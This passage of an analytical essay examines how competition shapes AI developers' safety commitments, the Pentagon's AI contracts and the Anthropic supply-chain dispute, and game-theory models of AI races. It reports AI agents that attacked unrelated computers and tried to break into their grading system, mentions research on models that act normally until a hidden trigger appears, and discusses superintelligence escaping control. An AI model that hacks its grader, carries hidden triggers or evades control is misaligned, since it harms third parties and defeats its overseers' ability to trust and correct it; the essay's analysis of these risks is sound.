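| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it thinks it has lost its lead |
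| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay when several developers are close together and one of them has weak safeguards. That is probably the most likely situation in a tight race, and the one where a promise to wait would matter most. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause in cases the commitments don't cover.

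The new policy is stricter in other ways. Anthropic has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it has to explain how its models compare with theirs, and its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust both have to approve the report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

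These clauses are good evidence that rivalry affects what developers are willing to promise, but weaker evidence about how they treat particular models, because a clause can remain in place for years without its condition ever being met.

### Less time for testing

A developer can also keep its rules unchanged but give its testers less time. The Decoder, an AI news site, mentions reports from shortly before the 2025 update that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so it had more than six months for tests and adjustments, and few close competitors for most of that time. The shorter reviews since then are consistent with pressure from competition.

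Another possible explanation is that OpenAI had learned to test faster. The 2025 framework relies more on automated tests, which can put thousands of questions about a known danger to every new version of a model. Experts might need weeks to do the same by hand. Automated tests are less good at finding dangers their designers did not think of, and finding those may require giving skilled people time to experiment. A shorter review could therefore be just as good for familiar risks but much worse for new ones. The number of days doesn't settle whether competition weakened testing, but reviews became faster after competition increased, which makes the change less reassuring.

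Anthropic's list of policy changes includes two similar cases. In one, from October 2024, the company extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six. It said the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. This is plausible, since a rushed test every three months may be less useful than a careful one every six.

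The second case looks worse. In May 2025, the same month it first put its stricter security standard into force, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company argued that the few employees capable of such a theft did not much affect the risks in question, which were mainly about large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards. This may well be right, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic changed its mind about the risk or found the requirement inconvenient.

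### Why safety can also pay

Competition also gives developers reasons to be careful. Landymore reports that businesses are Anthropic's main customers and that, according to OpenAI's president, they now supply most of OpenAI's revenue too. A business that lets an AI agent read its email and change its software could suffer serious harm if the agent leaks data or deletes files. It can ask for test results before signing a contract and leave if something goes wrong. It can also be liable for the agent's mistakes, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's advice, which gives it another reason to choose a reliable model.

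A developer's reputation is worth money too. Anthropic's prospectus lists its chief executive's reputation among the risks to investors, according to Nolan. Anthropic has promised to be careful, so a serious accident would probably hurt it more than it would hurt a company that had never made that promise.

An incident in 2026 gives some indication of how strong these reasons are in practice. A large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the system grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei thinks that a more capable group with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe, and that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet.

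Outside evaluators published an investigation in late August, which gave customers about a month to react before the third quarter ended. OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50% that quarter. Some customers may have left, but too few to outweigh the appeal of better models and lower prices, and large companies may take longer than a month to change supplier. Customers seem to reward safety much more when a failure would hurt them directly than when it shows that a future model might be dangerous to everyone.

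### Has there been a race to the top?

Anthropic argues that a company worried about AI should still compete. Amodei writes that refusing to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. The company therefore tries to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that others start to compete on safety too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

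If the argument is right, rivals will copy Anthropic's safety practices, and outsiders can check whether they do. In one respect they did. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. GovAI counts 11 other companies with such frameworks. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) finds that the three leading companies' frameworks share a basic structure, in which the company tests for dangerous capabilities during development and adds safeguards if it finds them. Some companies have also copied Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons.

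Anthropic's example was probably not the only cause. Governments persuaded 16 companies to promise such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. Anthropic deserves some credit for these requirements too, since lawmakers had its policy to work from, but a company that publishes a framework because the law requires it isn't competing on safety.

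Publishing a framework also requires little sacrifice compared with delaying a product. A better test of whether Anthropic raised its rivals' standards is whether they copied the most demanding part of its framework, a promise to stop if safeguards are inadequate, whatever others do. OpenAI allowed for exceptions in 2025, and Anthropic moved closer to its rivals' position in 2026 when it gave up the unconditional form of the promise.

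Anthropic has to stay near the front of AI development for its example to influence other companies, but its success also puts competitive pressure on them. After Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue, OpenAI responded with new models and price cuts, and there is no sign that it tried to win customers back by being safer. Google and others would have competed with OpenAI even if Anthropic had never existed, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic has sped up AI development. But its effect on rivals' prices and release schedules is easier to see than its effect on how carefully they treat their most dangerous models.

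Amodei now seems to accept that setting an example is not enough. He argues that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed only to the first step. The other two would also slow its competitors, and Amodei presents this as a way for developers to gain time without losing their commercial advantage. A follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes principles for legislation.

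Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives make the risks worse but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed slowing development. A common limit on progress would tend to protect whoever was ahead. That is a reason to be suspicious of the details, such as who sets the limits, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. A company that was behind would have found it harder to get attention for the same proposal.

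Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the essay, which required no sacrifice from them. If the race to the top works as Amodei hopes, their companies should give outside evaluators the same access while still trying to catch up.

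## How military buying works, and what happened when a developer refused a term

### Dropping the bans

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used image recognition to find vehicles, buildings and people in drone video. Google supplied some of the software. After staff protested in 2018, the company let the contract expire and promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. OpenAI's terms of service also banned "military and warfare" uses of its models, and Meta's licence for its Llama models had a similar ban.

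All three companies loosened these rules within about 13 months. OpenAI deleted its ban in January 2024, Meta made an exception for American defence and intelligence agencies that November, and Google withdrew its pledge in February 2025.

A ban on all military use also stops an army from using a chatbot to sort invoices. Fortune (2024) reported that much of the military's work with generative AI at the time seemed to be small projects and tests, and that a lot of its AI work was routine office work. OpenAI could therefore reasonably say that its old ban was too broad. Google could not reasonably say the same of its pledge, which covered only weapons, surveillance and other harmful uses. Withdrawing the pledge therefore affected only those uses.

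Google's executives justified the change by arguing that democracies should lead the world in AI. Meta's exception came days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military use. Anyone can download Llama's weights, so Meta's licence had mostly restrained armies that were willing to comply with it. Both companies also saw a new market. National rivalry and commercial interest favoured the same decision, and it is hard to tell which mattered more.

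### From prototype to classified network

The Pentagon buys frontier AI in stages. It pays several companies for prototypes, extends the contracts, and then puts the models on its classified networks. OpenAI's 2025 contract, for example, was an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most federal purchasing rules. If a prototype built under this kind of agreement succeeds, the Pentagon can often buy the finished product from the same company without a new competition. Being one of the first four suppliers could therefore be worth much more than the first contract.

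Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. The four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* reports that the models would run on existing military platforms, including the Maven Smart System. Google had agreed to work on that system, which grew out of the project the company left in 2018.

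The contracts also set up an exchange of information. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets for military tasks and briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, partly to inform which technologies they develop and release. The companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on AI strategy, brief it on how their models perform, and take part in tabletop exercises, in which officials and engineers play through a simulated crisis. A customer with this access may not need to spend much to influence a developer's plans.

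The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Biddle that this is a conflict of interest, and that the forecasts developers have offered so far rest on little evidence. When the contracts were new, she told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than these four contracts allowed. The Pentagon had also recently halved the office that oversees operational testing, so it would have given little support to a developer that wanted more time for tests.

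OpenAI amended its contract on 27 February 2026 to cover classified networks. Under the amendment, the company places engineers inside the military to help staff install and use its models. They can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region such as the Middle East. An engineer who spends months in one of these headquarters will learn which errors and refusals annoy its staff, and will probably take those complaints back to OpenAI. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight". When Biddle published the papers in September, the Pentagon had not yet released the other companies' equivalent agreements, so outsiders could not compare the terms.

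The four contracts are small by military standards. Their combined ceiling is $800 million over two years, or $400 million a year, which is about 0.04% of a total Pentagon budget of nearly $1 trillion and about 3% of the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026. Most of that request was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award, it had committed just under $2 million of the $200 million ceiling.

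### Changing the model for the customer

Developers train AI models to refuse some requests, such as how to make nerve gas, by showing them examples of these requests and rewarding them for declining. Developers can then measure the refusal rate, the share of test requests a model turns down. An army has legitimate reasons to want a low rate. For example, an analyst trying to protect a subway might need to know how nerve gas would spread through it, and a model built for the public may decline to answer.

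The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). The phrase appears in an updated version of OpenAI's contract. OpenAI says this version was a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the final contract omits it. But Biddle had requested only final documents, and none of those he received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed to him that the version with the clause was the signed one, then hours later told him to disregard the confirmation. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI accepted the clause, but OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed it.

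A clause like this could change a model in ways the customer didn't intend. If a developer has to report one overall refusal rate, rightly refusing to help with an unlawful order raises it as much as wrongly refusing to discuss nerve gas. The easiest way to satisfy the customer is then to train the model to comply with nearly everything. The effects of this training can also spread beyond the requests it was meant for. Requiring a separate test for unlawful orders in the contract would help.

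Anthropic had changed its model for the military as well. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin's decision in one of Anthropic's lawsuits, describes Claude Gov, a version the Pentagon had used since March 2025. The public version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity and can intervene. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Claude Gov's usage policy also allowed more, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

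Because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the public version in 2025, Claude refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The two limits that later caused the dispute were instead terms in a contract. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

### The argument over "any lawful use"

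In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop all usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

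The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces fight. A company that sells fighter jets doesn't approve their missions, and an officer can't stop during an operation to interpret a supplier's terms of service. Some commentators went further and compared AI with nuclear weapons, which no private company may control.

Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. For example, federal agencies can buy Americans' location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Nobody has time to read the records of millions of people, but an agency could use a model to turn them into a profile of each person. The law hasn't addressed this, so a promise to do only what is lawful gives little protection against it.

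Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet dependable enough to use in them, given the harm a mistake could cause. American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, but the Pentagon can change its own directive.

From December 2025 Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Lin describes the exchanges as respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain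 risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. These threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second implied that the military needed it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the designation. He also barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this covered even uses unrelated to military work, such as an army boot supplier using Claude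 for its payroll.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also faulted the company for insisting on its terms, wanting a say in operational decisions, questioning the use of Claude in a military operation, and becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet on 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

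Some of the memo's claims were weak. The evidence that Anthropic wanted to approve operations was an offer to consider exceptions. Michael said the company had told him the Pentagon could call in real time to ask for one. An Anthropic executive did question the use of Claude in an operation when talking to a software supplier, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company didn't object to that use.

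Government lawyers later described the designation more narrowly than Hegseth had. They said contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even to write software for a military system under a general licence, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But the designation had already begun to hurt Anthropic's business. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to another model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in total 2026 revenue. Those figures were a forecast of what the full ban might have done. Lin suspended the measures before her in March, and Anthropic's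 total revenue grew quickly all year.

### What the rivals accepted

A week before the deadline, a senior official was confident that two other developers would accept the Pentagon's term, but other sources were less sure, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Developers also differed in their willingness to do weapons work. xAI was the only frontier developer bidding outright in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI took part only to translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and stayed out of drone control and target selection.

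OpenAI made its deal on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and Altman called it "definitely rushed". But Biddle found a document dated 6 February in which OpenAI and the government had already agreed to expand OpenAI's contract. OpenAI would probably have done more military work whatever Anthropic decided, although Anthropic's refusal made OpenAI more valuable to the Pentagon.

OpenAI says its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. These terms seem to cover everything Anthropic asked for, and the main difference is who sets the limit. In the text OpenAI published, the weapons clause applies where the law or the Pentagon's own policy already requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, the clause would cover less, whereas Anthropic's limit would have stayed the same. OpenAI also relied on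 technical safeguards and its own staff. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater". His opinion deserves somewhat less weight because he was writing about a competitor on the day it replaced his company, but he was right that a clause tied to current policy is weaker than a fixed one.

By May the Pentagon had replacements for Claude. DW reported that it had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI) and the start-up Reflection to put AI on classified networks. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) says OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools were already in use for military scenarios, and the new agreements extended them to everyday operations. Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so these agreements presumably contain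 the "any lawful use" term.

### Claude and the war in Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's ban. Biddle recounts a Wall Street Journal report from March that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Claude in the campaign, including for "target identification". This didn't necessarily break the ban, because Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out.

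"Target identification" could mean, for example, that Claude summarized reports about a building officers already suspected, or that it picked the building from a long list. Neither use would violate Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons if a person decided on each strike.

An American strike on the first day of the war killed 120 schoolchildren. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part, he said he did not know, which fits Lin's finding that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but none of this establishes that Claude selected the school. According to the article, the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

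The episode shows how little a developer may know about how its model is used, which is a problem for any contractual limit, including OpenAI's. If the Pentagon used a model for mass surveillance on a classified network, the developer might never find out. Engineers inside the military could notice, as OpenAI hopes, but they would work alongside the people whose conduct they were supposed to report.

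### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Section 3252 dates from a time when Congress worried about foreign attacks on military computer systems, and companies can challenge a designation under it in an ordinary federal court. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review actions under that law. Anthropic therefore sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March 2026.

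Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
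| Actions under review | The designation, Trump's ban on federal use, and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | The designation only |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | A prompt notice and a later chance were enough |

The wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement. If a supplier openly tells an army that its software won't do certain things, it would be strange to call the supplier an adversary who might subvert the army's systems. It is easier to call the supplier a person who might manipulate how a product works, since that could describe anyone who builds limits into software.

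Even this reading is debatable, because the phrase about manipulation comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage and malice. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, seems to have thought so. At the hearing in May, she said she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness", according to Law & Crime. Her dissent concerned whether Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

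On free speech, however, both courts applied the same law, the First Amendment, but disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin noted that Anthropic's two limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and praised its work. Talk of a supply chain risk began only after the argument became public. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in Washington, treated Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term as a sufficient reason for Hegseth's action.

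Lin's account of the motive is more convincing. If the Pentagon had only wanted a supplier without limits, it could have accepted Amodei's offer to help it switch. Government lawyers also conceded in San Francisco that accepting the term on 27 February would not have been enough to prevent Anthropic's designation.

Katsas had a better argument about the risk than Lin allowed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* quotes his worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Lin answered that Anthropic can't access a deployed model, and that the Pentagon tests each new one before using it. But a developer could train unwanted behaviour into a model before delivering it, and tests might miss it. Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that a model can act normally until a particular trigger appears. This danger exists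 with every developer's models, though, and the government admitted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect. The remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company.

The judges also differed on how much to defer to the military during a war. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict.

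The two rulings can coexist in practice. The August ruling struck down the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, while the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors run. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the September decision. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the decision gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without any sign of hostility. The case was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

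### What the refusal says about motive

Hegseth described the penalty two days before Anthropic refused, so outsiders know much of what the company knew it could lose. The company might have thought he was bluffing or expected to win in court. It might also have hoped to impress customers and keep employees who had joined for its mission. Even so, it knowingly risked its entire business with the military and military contractors, a decision that is hard to explain by commercial incentives alone.

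Anthropic defended narrow limits. It had accepted offensive cyber operations and intelligence work, and it kept negotiating after Hegseth announced the designation. In April it offered federal agencies its Mythos model for cybersecurity. Its objection to autonomous weapons might disappear once its models become reliable enough, while its objection to mass surveillance would probably get stronger, since better models make surveillance easier. The refusal is good evidence only that Anthropic will give up money to avoid particular uses of its models.

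Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, is more sceptical. She told Biddle that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI proclaimed their red lines long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems". This criticism fits OpenAI better than Anthropic because, according to Lin, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The term "autonomous systems" could also cover systems that aren't weapons, such as a drone that finds its own way home.

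The refusal is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision, in the same month, to weaken its promise to pause development. If a pause achieves little because rivals carry on, refusing the Pentagon's term also achieves little, since rivals were ready to take over the work. Anthropic may care more about what people do with its own models than about what others do with theirs. Or it may have weighed the commercial losses, since losing the military as a customer would have hurt it, but falling behind at the frontier could have ruined it. If the second explanation is right, Anthropic will accept large commercial losses for its principles, but not the largest.

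The evidence about OpenAI is more ambiguous. It may have signed because it believed its safeguards were good enough, or mainly because it wanted to take its competitor's place. OpenAI says it rejected the "minimal refusal rates" clause, which would count slightly in its favour if the final contract confirms this.

Before 2026, a developer that refused a military term risked losing the contract. Since the dispute, it also has to consider that the government might exclude it from other companies' military work. A developer with many defence contractors as customers could lose far more revenue from such an exclusion than the Pentagon would pay it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain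 of their position.

Employees seem to have less influence than they used to. In 2018 a protest by Google's staff ended the company's part in Project Maven. In 2026 a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and both companies signed new agreements with the Pentagon.

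## How rivalry can lower safety: models of a race

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause because it expected less careful rivals to continue if it stopped. Governments often reason the same way about each other. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this reasoning is right and how much it reduces safety. Nobody can measure most of the quantities involved, so the models use illustrative numbers, not estimates.

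### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

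Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Winning that way is worth almost s − D to the follower, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's chance of avoiding a disaster and 1 − e is the value of the leader's success to the follower. The follower therefore undercuts the leader if s − D is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e. So the leader can choose a safety level as high as D/e, up to a maximum of 1, without being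 undercut. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same formula for the leading team.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster. If it chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. The follower would prefer this, because winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to it and losing would be worth only 0.3. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, and the risk drops to 20%. If neither team has a lead and they feel any enmity, the winner takes no precautions.

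In this version the leader always wins, so the follower never builds its more dangerous AI. But the threat that it might is enough to make the leader take risks, so a developer can cut its precautions even when it is ahead and prefers to be careful.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and his co-authors also ask what happens if the teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number µ. A high µ means that capability matters a lot compared with cutting corners. With µ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

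| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because each has to plan for an average race, in which reducing precautions gains it little. A team that can see a rival just behind it has to reduce its precautions a lot to stay ahead. Frontier developers are probably closest to the bottom row, because they release models every few months and publish their test scores.

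The paper's abstract says more information increases the danger, but the paper itself mentions exceptions. For example, with two teams and both µ and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

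The model leaves out some reasons to be careful, such as the risk of losing customers after an accident. It also assumes that, at maximum enmity, a team considers a disaster no worse than a rival's victory. This is a strange assumption if the disaster is human extinction, and dropping it changes the conclusions substantially.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

States have an extra reason to race, which political scientists call the security dilemma. When a state takes steps to protect itself, others may feel less safe and respond in kind, and everyone can end up less secure. Abraham, Kavner and Moon note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, that this happens especially when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. The dilemma is severe for AI because it is dual-use, and a data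 centre looks the same from a satellite whatever its owner is training. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states may both think they are ahead or both think they are falling behind.

Whether rivals can escape a race depends on what they would do if they trusted each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma and named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma needs punishments because both sides gain by cheating, whereas in a stag hunt each side mainly needs to be confident that the other is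 complying.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple way to tell which game describes a race. Here p is the probability that superintelligence escapes human control and ruins everyone, W is the value of winning safely, and X is the harm of ruin. The outcome is worth 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. If the other side holds back, racing alone is worth (1 − p)W − pX. This is negative when p is greater than W/(W + X), so holding back is better and the race is a stag hunt. That threshold is 10% if ruin is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

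Fear of losing to a rival is the usual reason people give for racing, but the harm of losing doesn't appear in this formula. It instead affects how much each side needs to trust the other. Suppose the risk is 20% and ruin is 9 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it sees at least a 44% chance that its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad, that threshold rises to 71%. Intense fear of a Chinese victory therefore makes an agreement harder to reach, but it doesn't make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

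One reader of the essay objected that leaders do not weigh outcomes impartially. A leader who expects superintelligence to save them from dying of old age might value winning almost as much as they fear ruin, and would then tolerate a nearly 50% risk of ruin.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, extend the 2013 model to let a disaster be much worse than losing. Each of two states either pauses or races, and a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, a figure they base on surveys of experts. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a bitter rival is worth 0. For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas imply the following:

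- If a disaster is worth more than about −1.6, both states race.
- Between −1.6 and −8.9, they are in a stag hunt.
- Below −8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

If the states are twice as uncertain about the technology, these thresholds move to about −0.8 and −2.2, because cutting corners gives a state a less reliable advantage. Roussel and colleagues also find a case where the leader is far enough ahead to pause, but the follower keeps racing because the pause gives it a chance to catch up.

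Despite its title, the RAND report doesn't really contradict any of this. Abraham and colleagues find that states speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the risks they perceive. When the perceived risks exceed the advantage, states may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Their model assumes that one of the two countries will definitely build AGI, so the countries can choose only how fast they move. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

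Whether a race becomes a stag hunt therefore depends on how dangerous the people in charge think superintelligence is. Public concern isn't enough if the government doesn't share it. Roussel and his co-authors cite polls, open letters and government summits as signs that concern is rising, but Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would follow human intentions.

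### Can a race defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) agree with many supporters of racing that the first state with superintelligence could overpower every other state's army, and that governments know this. But they argue that these are reasons not to race.

A race to build superintelligence could lead to war. If the United States were about to gain the ability to neutralise China's nuclear weapons, China would have a reason to attack American data centres first. China might not attack if it didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. It also might not attack if it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but the construction and electricity use would be hard to hide. Better security could stop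 Chinese spies from stealing the model and erasing the American lead, but it would also make an attack more tempting.

Even if the United States avoided a war, it would still have to control its AI. A permanent military advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, since rivals would otherwise have time to catch up or intervene. But the faster AI improves, the less time there is to learn how to control it. If the United States did keep control, the few people in charge of an AI that could defeat China's army could probably also ignore American courts and elections.

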